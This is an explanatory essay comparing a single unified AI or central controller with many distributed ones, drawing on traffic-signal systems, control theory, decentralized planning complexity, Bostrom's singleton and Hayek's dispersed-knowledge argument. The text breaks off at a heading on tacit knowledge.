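# One large AI or many specialised ones: is a single intelligence a poor way to control a large system?

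## What is meant by one controller or many

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that far outperforms people in almost every field. Many descriptions present it as a single machine that takes in data from every sensor within reach, forms one estimate of the state of the world, and directs every action towards one goal. Critics consider this a poor way to control anything large. They expect many smaller systems, each with its own job and its own share of the data, to achieve more with the same resources. The choice between central and local control is much older than AI. Engineers who run power grids, buildings and roads have terms for it, though they do not all use them in the same way.

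E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research and one of the critics, argued in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he meant a collective, self-regulating system that includes all living things and their environment, and he contrasted it with the common depiction of a machine that takes in information and acts on it autonomously. The narrator of *one a story*, a work of fiction, is such a machine, a single mind at work in homes, factories and offices across the world, "a billion ears listening; a billion voices speaking". The narrator observes that human societies lose coherence as they grow, and that nothing as vast as a city had ever before acted as a single organism.

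### Controllers, feedback and sensor fusion

A controller is a device, program or person that turns measurements into actions. Traffic signals are a good example because cities have tried many ways of controlling them. A signal controller sets which streams of traffic get a green light and for how long.

The simplest traffic signals use no live measurements. An engineer counts the traffic on typical days and works out a timetable of green lights, which the signals repeat whatever happens on the road. Control engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, detectors measure the traffic, the controller adjusts the lights, and the detectors measure the effect on the queues. This feedback lets the signals respond to events that nobody planned for. In a 1993 trial in Toronto, a British closed-loop system named SCOOT cut delays by 14% on average against the city's existing timetables,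 and by 61% after a baseball game, according to the Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999). But Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner point out in *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) that live control needs much more sensing, communication and computing than a timetable does.

Each sensor covers only part of the road network. The usual detector is a wire loop under the road, which registers vehicles reliably but only at one point. Cameras can measure the position and speed of every vehicle within their range, and vehicles with radio links can transmit their own. Sensor fusion means combining these measurements into one estimate of the state of the system, such as the length of every queue in the city. Either one controller or several can then act on that estimate.

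### Central, distributed and layered control

Under central control, a single controller receives all the measurements and chooses all the actions. In a city's road network, this would be one computer that sets the lights at every junction. If x is the state of the whole network and u is the full list of signal settings, the controller is a single function, u = π(x). Its model can include the effect of each junction on the next, so in principle it can find the best plan for the whole city. However, Wang and colleagues explain that the complexity of finding that plan grows exponentially with the number of junctions. If each junction has four possible settings, ten junctions have 4¹⁰ joint settings, about a million, and a hundred junctions have about 10⁶⁰.

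No computer can check 10⁶⁰ plans, so working systems look for a good plan rather than the best one. SCOOT's central computer tests only small adjustments. It may move each change of the lights by one to four seconds. Once per cycle it may shift a junction's timing relative to its neighbours by four seconds, and every five minutes or so it reviews the cycle length for a whole region.

Distributed control gives each junction its own controller. The controller at junction i uses its local measurements xᵢ and any messages mᵢ it receives, so uᵢ = πᵢ(xᵢ, mᵢ). SURTRAC, a system in Pittsburgh, works this way, and its neighbouring junctions exchange messages. Authors use the terms differently. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, call controllers "distributed" if they exchange messages and "decentralised" if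 they don't, whereas Wang and colleagues use "decentralised" for both.

The messages matter more when the parts affect one another more strongly. *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2009) gives the example of cars, which move independently on the road unless one is roped to another. Neighbouring junctions are also linked, because each green light sends a group of vehicles on to the next junction, but the link weakens with distance. The Department for Transport suggests that isolated control may suit junctions more than about 1 km apart, and engineers divide a SCOOT network into regions at roads long enough that a lack of coordination does not matter. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them, and separate controllers lose little in such a system.

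Layered control puts fast local controllers under slower ones, which use more data and set the local controllers' targets. An upper controller picks a target g = Π(x), and each junction then picks uᵢ = πᵢ(xᵢ, g, mᵢ). This formula appears in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that uses the terms of control engineering to describe AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal). The pattern is common, and *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) uses one set of terms for layers in clothing, bacteria, robots and human movement.

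SCATS, a traffic signal system developed in Sydney, ran more than 4,000 sets of signals in Victoria in 2018 and has a layered design. According to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*, detectors send data to a central computer at the end of every green period, and the computer then adjusts the length of the cycle, the share of green for each movement and the timing between junctions. Within those limits, the junction's own controller can end a green early when vehicles stop arriving, which the central computer can't do because it receives the data only after the green has ended.

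Nearly all working signal systems combine central and local control. All ten adaptive systems in a National Academies Press review operate on two or more levels. RHODES, an American system, issues the command to end a green based on its own traffic estimates, while SCATS leaves that choice to the junction. SCOOT, which engineers often cite as the model of central control, still lets junctions skip a phase when no vehicle is waiting for it. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions to make centrally and work out how quickly each one is needed.

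### Four kinds of unity

"One" in "one large AI" can mean at least four things. A system can have one objective, so that all its parts work towards the same result. It can have one pool of information, which every part can use. It can have one point of decision. And it can have one trained model, so that every part runs the same learned program. Ordinary systems can have some of these without the others, although people commonly picture a superintelligence as having all four.

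Separate controllers can share one objective. Some engineers run traffic signals by a rule called max-pressure, under which each junction sets its own green lights according to the queues around it, so as to keep those queues in balance. No centre collects the data or approves the choices, yet the purpose of the rule is to raise throughput across the whole network. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a rule that serves the longest queue at each junction, which fails when the roads are full. Junctions under max-pressure all follow the same rule, but separate controllers can also share an aim and nothing else, like the members of a search party who spread out across a hillside without radios.

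A market is nearly the reverse. Traders on an exchange can all see the same prices, so in that limited sense they share information, but each has a separate aim, makes separate decisions and reasons differently. In a referendum, one count decides for everyone, but the voters differ in what they want and what they know.

Separate controllers can run the same model, and this is the case that matters most for AI. A fleet of self-driving cars can run identical software while each car uses its own sensors and drives to its own passenger's destination. By 1999, more than 170 towns and cities had the SCOOT traffic control system. The core program is the same in all of them, but Southampton and São Paulo are not under one traffic controller.

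The kinds of unity, such as a shared pool of information, can also change over a system's life. In centralised training with decentralised execution, information about the whole road network guides the training of traffic signal controllers in a simulator. Once on the street, each controller acts only on local observations.

In this debate, a single will means one objective pursued through one point of decision. Max-pressure traffic signals share an objective, but each junction makes its own decisions. A referendum produces one decision from voters who may want different things. An argument against one kind of unity may therefore not apply to the others. If a city does better by letting junctions end their own green lights, that counts against a single point of decision, but it isn't a reason to give the junctions different goals.

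### Bostrom's singleton and Hall's two brains

Much of the debate about AI uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, or one in which a self-enforcing moral code has spread to everyone.

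Nick Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many different independent agents with their own goals. He acknowledged that some singletons would have extra layers of bureaucracy, and that a bad one would put all of civilisation at risk. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton can govern through millions of local controllers, so proof that central controllers are inefficient would not refute his view.

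In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, as many human tasks are beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it grows by adding more of them or by organising them better. Under the definition that Leo and Pablo take from the book in *Collective superintelligence*, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing firms, states and scientific communities do not meet this definition, so Weyl, who finds superintelligence in the past, is using the word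 in a different sense from Bostrom.

Bostrom argued that each form could eventually build the others, so all three have the same reach in the long run. In the short run they suit different work. In the reading guide's example, a person looking up a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner if they worked ten times as fast, whereas ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. The collective form needs a task that divides into parts, and it usually has more communication overhead. A group can bring more kinds of knowledge to a problem, but the guide does not treat this as a general advantage of the collective form, because a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times.

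In Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, made the opposing case by asking whether, given two brains' worth of resources, it is more effective to build "one big brain or two small ones". Evolution produced intelligence several times, in octopuses, birds and primates, and at some point it typically settled on many smaller brains. Hall guessed that artificial minds would follow a Zipf distribution, in which the number of minds of a given size is inversely proportional to that size. He also guessed that the largest would not be far above the human level, partly because minds with different biases have different insights. Read literally, the Zipf distribution implies a mixture of large and small minds, because if minds ten times as large are a tenth as common, the large ones have as much total brain capacity as the small ones.

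The biological evidence is suggestive at most. Food supply and skull size limit animal brains in ways that do not apply to a data centre, and Hall allowed that new hardware may shift the balance. His question is still useful because it holds resources fixed. A giant computer will beat a small one at most things, so comparing the two does not show which architecture is better. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala (2017) places Hall with the economist Robin Hanson and the author Magnus Vinding among the critics of scenarios in which a single AI takes off on its own. K. Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialised AI services is a related idea.

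### What "poor architecture" could mean

Given the same resources, one architecture can be slower, more expensive, less accurate or more fragile than another. A design that avoids one of these faults often has another.

*Distributed Model Predictive Control of Buildings and Energy Hubs* (2021) compares the computing time of a central and a distributed controller in simulations with increasing numbers of energy suppliers and consumers. The central controller's computing time kept rising, while the distributed controller's levelled off. The simulations left out the time that messages take, which was assumed to be small. They are better evidence of how computing time grows with system size than of which controller is faster at a given size.

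A central controller tends to be more accurate. With all the data and enough time to use them, it can do at least as well as several controllers that each have part of the data, since it could always copy their choices. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) accordingly expects performance to fall as designers split a building's heating among more controllers, but treats the loss as worth considering in exchange for robustness. A central controller is a single point of failure, as *Deployment Architectures for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2019) observes, and it must stay in contact with every sensor and every device it operates.

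Local control also has weaknesses when something breaks. Frost and Nieße studied software agents that manage a neighbourhood's solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, in a case where an attacker has compromised one agent. A local controller can cut off that agent and warn its neighbours, but it often knows too little about the other agents to hand the lost task to one of them. A central controller can do this easily. Frost and Nieße score their designs separately on time to a solution, solution quality and number of messages, which shows when a design gains on one measure but loses on another.

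Surveys found that the SCOOT traffic signal system cut delays by 23% in Worcester and 30% in Southampton, and the Department for Transport cites these figures as evidence for the system. The signals it replaced in that comparison responded to traffic at their own junctions without coordination, so the surveys show the value of coordination but do not show whether it requires a central computer. The National Academies Press review, which covers both more and less centralised designs, concludes that differences in concept do not always lead to significantly different performance on the road.

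## The case for a single unified intelligence

A central controller with all the data can copy whatever a group of local controllers would do, and it can depart from their choices whenever it finds something better. This dominance argument is the core of the case for a single intelligence. Economists know it as a puzzle about firms. In *The limits of firms*, Williamson (2014) asked why a large firm can't do everything a collection of small firms can, and more.

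### The dominance argument

Suppose each of a city's n junctions sets its lights by its own rule, uᵢ = πᵢ(xᵢ, mᵢ), where xᵢ is its local measurements and mᵢ is the messages it receives. A single computer that receives every measurement and has a copy of every rule can work out each message, because the messages depend only on data it already has. It can then apply the rules to get the same settings u₁, …, uₙ, so the traffic moves exactly as before. If some local controllers choose at random, the computer can draw from the same probabilities and do equally well on average.

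Every plan open to the local controllers is therefore also open to the central one. Let D be the set of distributed plans, C the set of central plans, and J a measure of performance such as vehicles served per hour. Since D is a subset of C,

max J over C ≥ max J over D.

If the junctions are too far apart to affect one another, the central controller does only as well as the local ones.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved a version of this for teams whose members observe different parts of the world and share one reward. If sending messages doesn't reduce that reward, no team can do better than one whose members report everything they observe and follow the best joint plan. Their proof also works by imitation. If some members of a team keep quiet or even lie, a fully informed team can calculate which messages they would have sent, act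 as if it had received only those, and earn the same reward. Extra information therefore can't make its best plan worse. Mathematically, a fully informed team is the same as one agent with several sets of controls. The argument supports pooling data and planning jointly, however many machines carry out the plan.

Williamson called the business version selective intervention. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, explains that one big firm would copy the small firms except where it expected a net gain from stepping in. If this were possible, Williamson argued, a single firm would organise all economic activity. According to Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, Williamson's explanation for why this doesn't happen is that managers find it difficult to commit to leaving the other projects alone. This matters because people work differently when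 they expect interference. It would matter less in an AI system whose parts have no interests of their own.

### What a message can carry

Separate controllers can narrow the gap by sending one another messages, but a message can't contain more information about the facts than the data behind it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the fact that matters, X the original data and M a message computed from X. Then

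I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a queue at a junction is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 7 vehicles. An exact count gives 3 bits of information. If the junction's controller reports only whether the queue is short (0 to 3) or long (4 to 7), the neighbouring controller gets 1 bit, and its best guess at the exact length is right a quarter of the time. It cannot recover the other 2 bits by processing the report. But if it only needs to know whether the queue is longer than three vehicles, the 1-bit report is as good as the exact count.

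*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to agents built on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. It compares one agent that has the full context, including its own earlier reasoning, with several agents that pass written messages to each other. The single agent could generate the same messages and answer from them in the same way, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the group's. In the experiments, one agent generally matched or beat the groups when both could use the same amount of reasoning text.

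The guarantee covers only an agent that makes full use of its context, and language models often lose track of relevant passages in long or noisy inputs. Tran and Kiela represent such an agent as working from a damaged copy of X. The inequality ranks the original data above both the damaged copy and the messages, but it doesn't rank those two against each other. A group that filters the material well may therefore beat one agent that reads all of it badly. *PACE* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, adds that the bound applies only at a fixed total budget of reasoning, and that groups can avoid it when a task needs separate contexts or several external tools at once.

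The inequality favours the part of the system that has the original data, which isn't always the centre. In the SCATS traffic system, for example, a junction's controller has newer data than the central computer while a light is green.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The dominance argument is valid, so its critics have to dispute its assumptions.

Pynadath and Tambe assume that sending a message carries no penalty and that every message arrives immediately and without errors. They acknowledge that real settings rarely meet this condition, although some may come close enough for the model to be useful.

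The proof also assumes unlimited computing, because it compares the best possible plans and ignores the computing needed to find them. The central controller has to do all the work of the local controllers before it can improve on them, and searching for a better joint plan can take far more.

Finally, whoever has local knowledge must be able to report it in full and do so truthfully. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, every agent can transmit its entire observation and none has private goals. A traffic sensor under the road meets both conditions. But an experienced shopkeeper may notice that customers are losing interest without being able to put it into figures, and a department head who wants a larger budget may prefer not to report everything.

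Each argument against a single intelligence depends on rejecting at least one of these assumptions. Economists who stress dispersed knowledge doubt that people can report all they know, and students of organisations doubt that reports are easy to produce and honest. Control engineers point to delays, which also grow with the physical size of a machine. Supporters of specialised AI services can argue that computing is limited and that a small system built for one job needs less. If all the assumptions are true, the proof holds and many controllers can't outperform one.

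### Side effects between neighbours

A central controller can do better than local ones when an action in one place affects another. Suppose 100 vehicles are waiting at junction A to drive along a main road through junction B. Another 40 are waiting at A on a cross street that leads out of the area, and no more vehicles arrive. A can let through 40 vehicles a minute in any mix. B also serves other roads, so it can take only 25 a minute from A. The example ignores driving time between the junctions.

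If A's controller always gives the green light to its longer queue, it sends 40 vehicles towards B in each of the first two minutes. Only 25 a minute get through B, so after two minutes 30 vehicles are stuck between the junctions, and no vehicles have left the cross street. The cross street now has the longer queue, which clears in the third minute. The rest of the main-road traffic clears in the fourth.

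A controller in charge of both junctions would send 25 vehicles a minute towards B and use the rest of A's capacity for the cross street.

| Vehicles still in the area | A serves its longer queue | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 115 | 100 |
| After 2 minutes | 90 | 60 |
| After 3 minutes | 25 | 25 |
| After 4 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The columns total 230 vehicle-minutes of waiting under the local rule and 185 under the joint plan, a saving of about 20%. A's controller can't detect the mistake from its own traffic counts, because A lets through 40 vehicles in each of the first two minutes under both plans. The loss from the local rule would be greater if the road between the junctions had room for fewer than 30 vehicles, since the queue would then reach back into A and block the cross street too.

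However, the same saving is possible without a central controller. If B's controller sends A's controller a single number, 25, and both aim to clear the whole area, A's controller can work out the joint plan. Max-pressure signals also work without a central controller. A central controller has a greater advantage when side effects are numerous and hard to foresee, because designers may not know in advance which messages the local controllers will need.

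### No need to bargain

Decision-makers with separate goals also have to reach agreement, which takes time and effort. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining took no time, effort or money, people would settle the side effects of their actions efficiently among themselves, whoever held the legal rights at the start. For example, a factory and the neighbours who breathe its smoke would agree on the best amount of smoke. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recalls that Coase did not believe bargaining was costless and wanted economists to study its costs.

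Williamson's work describes when those costs become high. Nobody can foresee everything, so complex contracts always have gaps. Simple contracts still work well if both sides can easily find another partner. The advantage shifts towards a single firm when the two sides depend on each other, for example because a supplier has built machinery that is useful to only one customer. If something unexpected then happens and a lot of money is at stake, either side may abandon the spirit of the deal and both adapt too slowly, whereas inside one firm a manager can decide.

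If all the parts of an AI system pursued one objective, they would have nothing to bargain over. Several AI systems with the same objective would also avoid the effort of bargaining, so this gain comes from the shared objective and does not require all decisions to be made in one place.

Coase's argument also complicates the case for one controller. If communication costs nothing, a central controller does at least as well as any group, but people who bargain at no cost reach an efficient result too. The choice between one controller and many therefore depends on which has lower costs in practice. Williamson makes the same point about firms, arguing that a cost affects the choice between a market and a hierarchy only if it differs between the two.

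### How hard it is to plan for separate agents

Planning for separate agents can take far more computing than planning for one. The best-known result comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, published by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues in 2002. They studied agents that act over a limited number of steps in a world that changes partly at random. The agents share one reward, but each receives only its own observations. A plan specifies what each agent does after every possible sequence of its observations, and the problem is to decide whether any plan earns an expected reward of at least K. When there are fewer steps than possible states of the world, this problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial information and NEXP-complete for two or more.

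PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly whenever it had a choice. Roughly speaking, even writing down and checking a correct answer may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

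Every PSPACE problem is also in NEXP. Most experts expect that no algorithm can solve every case of a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody has proved it. For NEXP-complete problems, there is a proof. If a widely held conjecture is true, the hardest cases of NEXP-complete problems take more than exponential time.

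The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of tiles can cover a huge square board so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the planning problem, each of two agents receives the position of one square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent received. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. They are sure to lose no points only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole board, so whoever plans for them has to solve the whole puzzle. Twenty binary digits can specify a board about a million squares wide, with about a trillion squares in total. A single agent that received both positions would only need to choose two tiles that fit.

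An agent working alone can condense everything it has observed into one estimate of the state of the world. Separate agents generally have no such shared estimate, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out. Each has to allow for what the others may have observed and how they will act on it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give the example of two robots pushing a box together. Stopping to exchange information would take time the robots could spend pushing.

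The extra difficulty comes from limits on communication. Pynadath and Tambe proved that free communication reduces the team's problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same class as a single agent's problem. If the team's combined observations also reveal the exact state of the world, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

The result is therefore weaker evidence for a single intelligence than it may seem. In these problems, one central planner writes the plans, and the agents then carry them out separately. A superintelligence that could not exchange data quickly enough with distant machines would have to write the same kind of plan, and would face the same NEXP-complete problem. If its links were fast enough to avoid this, separate agents with equally good links could pool their data too.

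Worst-case results also don't settle what happens in practice, because many real problems have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) examines agents whose actions don't affect one another's surroundings or observations, and whose combined observations reveal the state of the world. Their planning problem is only NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the agents also share a single goal and every action carries the same penalty, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. Separate controllers were already a reasonable choice for these systems, however, because they are nearly decomposable.

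Designers can also accept a plan that is good enough. Bernstein and colleagues mention methods that improve a plan gradually. At best, these guarantee that no small change would make the plan better. The single-agent problem isn't easy either, since exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem.

### Why AI might come closer to the assumptions

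Human organisations are a long way from free communication and unlimited computing. AI systems could come closer, so the dominance argument is more relevant to them than to a company or a government. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow as computers improve. Current language models can take in several books within seconds. Digital systems can have much larger working memories than people, and engineers can copy a system along with everything it has learned. Identical models can also share the adjustments that training makes to each of them, whereas people have to put most of what they learn into words to share it. Training one general model may bring further gains.

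Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical upper limit of intelligence, which takes the form of a single agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, had earlier defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π,

where V_μ^π is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight of that environment. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a mathematical construction by Hutter. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it is a guide to what perfect use of information would achieve and says little about which design works best on a limited budget.

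Some researchers doubt that intelligence has a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts realists, who regard intelligence as one universal capacity, with pluralists, who see many capacities that suit different surroundings. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work very poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. For pluralists, such cases are evidence against a single best form of intelligence. But a central controller with enough computing could use the ants' method in the desert and landmarks in the forest, so the dominance argument does not depend on the realist view. The pluralists' objection is stronger when computing is scarce and one system can't keep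 every method ready.

Genewein and colleagues allow for alternatives to a single mind. A superintelligence, they say, may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They also consider it possible that advanced AIs will form large collectives of similar, closely cooperating units, or that diverse specialists will organise themselves through something like a market. Fast copying and sharing would make it easier to send all the data to a centre, but also easier for separate systems to coordinate.

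## The argument from dispersed knowledge

The dominance argument assumes a controller that already has all the data. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that getting the data to the controller was the hard part. He made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) against the idea that a government could plan a whole economy, and critics of a single superintelligence still use it.

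### Hayek's argument and the price of tin

Hayek's essay was part of a long dispute called the socialist calculation debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a state owning every factory and machine would have no real market prices for them, and so could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand.

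Hayek conceded to the planners that if someone had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available resources, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". He objected that nobody ever has this information, because it exists only in scattered pieces that are often incomplete and contradict one another.

Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is practical and local rather than scientific. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts also change daily. A factory keeps running because its managers make constant small adjustments, such as finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central board, because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter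 for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

But the man on the spot knows too little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way there is less tin for everyone else, and the price rises. Users of tin only need to know that it has become harder to get compared with other things, not which of the two events happened.

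Suppose one factory would lose £50 for each tonne of tin it replaced with another metal, and a second would lose £500. If the price of tin goes up by £200 a tonne, the first factory switches and the second keeps buying. The tin goes to the factory that needs it more, although neither has told anyone its figure. Demand for the substitute then rises, so its price changes too, and the adjustment spreads.

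Like the one-bit report on a traffic queue, a price leaves out nearly everything but can still give the receiver enough information to act. Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result, and that real prices adjust imperfectly.

### Three objections that often get merged

People who cite Hayek often treat three objections to a central planner as one. Suppose a planner allocates flour to a city's bakeries. It may have every figure it needs but too little time to work out the best allocation, which is a problem of computing. It may have enough time but only last week's figures, which is a problem of collecting data. Or the bakers may be unable to explain how they judge tomorrow's demand, or may exaggerate it to get more flour, which economists would call a problem of eliciting knowledge.

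A faster computer helps with the first problem and better sensors help with the second, but neither gives a baker a reason to be honest. Hayek's essay relies mainly on the difficulty of collecting and using local knowledge, while the best-known replies to him are about computing.

### The cost of computing a plan

About thirty years after his original essay, Lange suggested solving the equations for a whole economy on an electronic computer. He thought this would take less than a second, and that the market's process of trial and error now looked old-fashioned.

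The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out what the computer would have to do. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, starts from linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. The planner chooses a list of outputs y to

maximise v·y, subject to Cy ≤ x,

where v lists the value of each product, x lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource each product uses up. With n variables and m constraints, the best general guarantee Shalizi cites for coming within ε of the best plan is a number of steps proportional to

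(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If m grows in proportion to n, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the time depends on ε only through a logarithm.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi supposed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a central plan has to treat the same product in different places as separate variables. With only a thousand locations, there would be 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

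Shalizi's figure of one second was generous for 2012, when good commercial software needed a few minutes on a desktop machine. He guessed that reaching one second would take six or eight more doublings of computing speed, or about a decade. If speed has kept doubling at that rate, desktop machines reached one second in about 2022 and have become four to eight times faster since. That would cut the thousand years to between 125 and 250 on one machine. A large AI data centre has many thousands of processors, so it could finish within a year if the work divided evenly among them.

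In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to his critics, Shalizi (2012) explained that parallel computing brings large gains only if the problem can be split into weakly connected parts, which means it must be nearly decomposable. Finding such a split is itself a hard computing problem, and an economy may not have a good one, since nearly every product needs labour.

Better algorithms could matter more than faster machines. The table uses Shalizi's starting point of one second for 12 million variables and varies only how fast computing time grows.

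| Computing time grows as | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
| n^3.5 | about 1,000 years |
| n^2.5 | about 1 year |
| n² | about 12 days |
| n | about 17 minutes |

Since 2012, theorists have lowered the exponent for general linear programs to about 2.4, but their algorithms are not yet practical for problems of this size. More detail would increase the computing time, to about 30 trillion years by the n^3.5 formula if the plan had to distinguish a million places and dates instead of a thousand.

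The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued that planning is feasible. Cockshott's method, from a 1990 paper that Shalizi examines, starts with a list of desired outputs and calculates the inputs they require. For n products with an average of k direct inputs each, the computing time grows only as kn log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. With 12 billion products and 100 inputs each, one pass through the data takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, a small job for a data centre.

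Shalizi agrees that this calculation is easy but denies that it is the planning problem. The calculation assumes the planner has already decided how much of everything to produce, and that there is only one way to make each product. If a factory can make a part from either steel or aluminium, the better choice depends on what else needs those metals. Adding up the inputs for a given plan is at most one step in finding a good plan, and the planner would have to repeat it many times. The criticism is convincing for an economy in which producers have alternatives.

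Shalizi's estimate is less decisive than it looks, because it measures the time needed to come close to the best possible plan, and markets don't find that plan either. Many activities have large fixed costs, such as running a flight whether or not it is full. No general algorithm handles these well, but they also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which traders who deal in pairs reach a set of equilibrium prices in time proportional to n² log(1/ε), faster than any central method he knew of. The outcome depends on who trades with whom first. A central computer could simulate those trades and get an equally good result, provided it had data on what every trader wanted and could make. The objection about computing therefore becomes an objection about data. Shalizi describes the difficulties as a matter of scale, not principle, and expects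 the range of problems that planners can solve to grow with computing power.

### Data that reaches the centre by itself

Many of Hayek's examples are now easy to record. A shipping company can track the free space on its vessels, and a sensor can register that a machine has stopped. An AI connected to these sources doesn't have to wait for a clerk to summarise them, and it can keep the details that statistics leave out. If it runs as many copies, they can share their working data directly.

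Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a simple model to examine what this does to organisations. A headquarters and two local managers, of cafés for example, each decide how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They then share the proceeds according to what each contributes. Let λ, which is at least 1, be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of that value (before joint direction raises it) that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Leaving out the terms that are the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

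λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, joint direction would have to multiply it by more than 1.6.

This formula assumes that the manager's knowledge can move to headquarters along with ownership of the café. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café and the manager has less reason to make an effort, so local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes more knowledge transferable, so the formula applies again.

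They treat the limits of computing separately. If headquarters can process information from only K of its N branches, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, joint direction must multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle ten branches, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The model shows what would follow if AI made local knowledge transferable, but it doesn't show that AI will do so. In the model, the only advantage of local ownership is that it motivates the managers. If the branches were parts of one AI system and had no interests of their own, that advantage would disappear. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that delay could still favour local control.

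Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. Across American retail, the combined market share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

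These cases show that a headquarters can take over decisions that once depended on someone in the shop. They are weaker evidence about planning an entire economy. Walmart's managers can see what suppliers charge and what customers will pay, and can judge a decision by its profit. A planner in charge of everything would have no outside market to supply those figures. Rising concentration may also have causes other than better information.

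### Tacit knowledge

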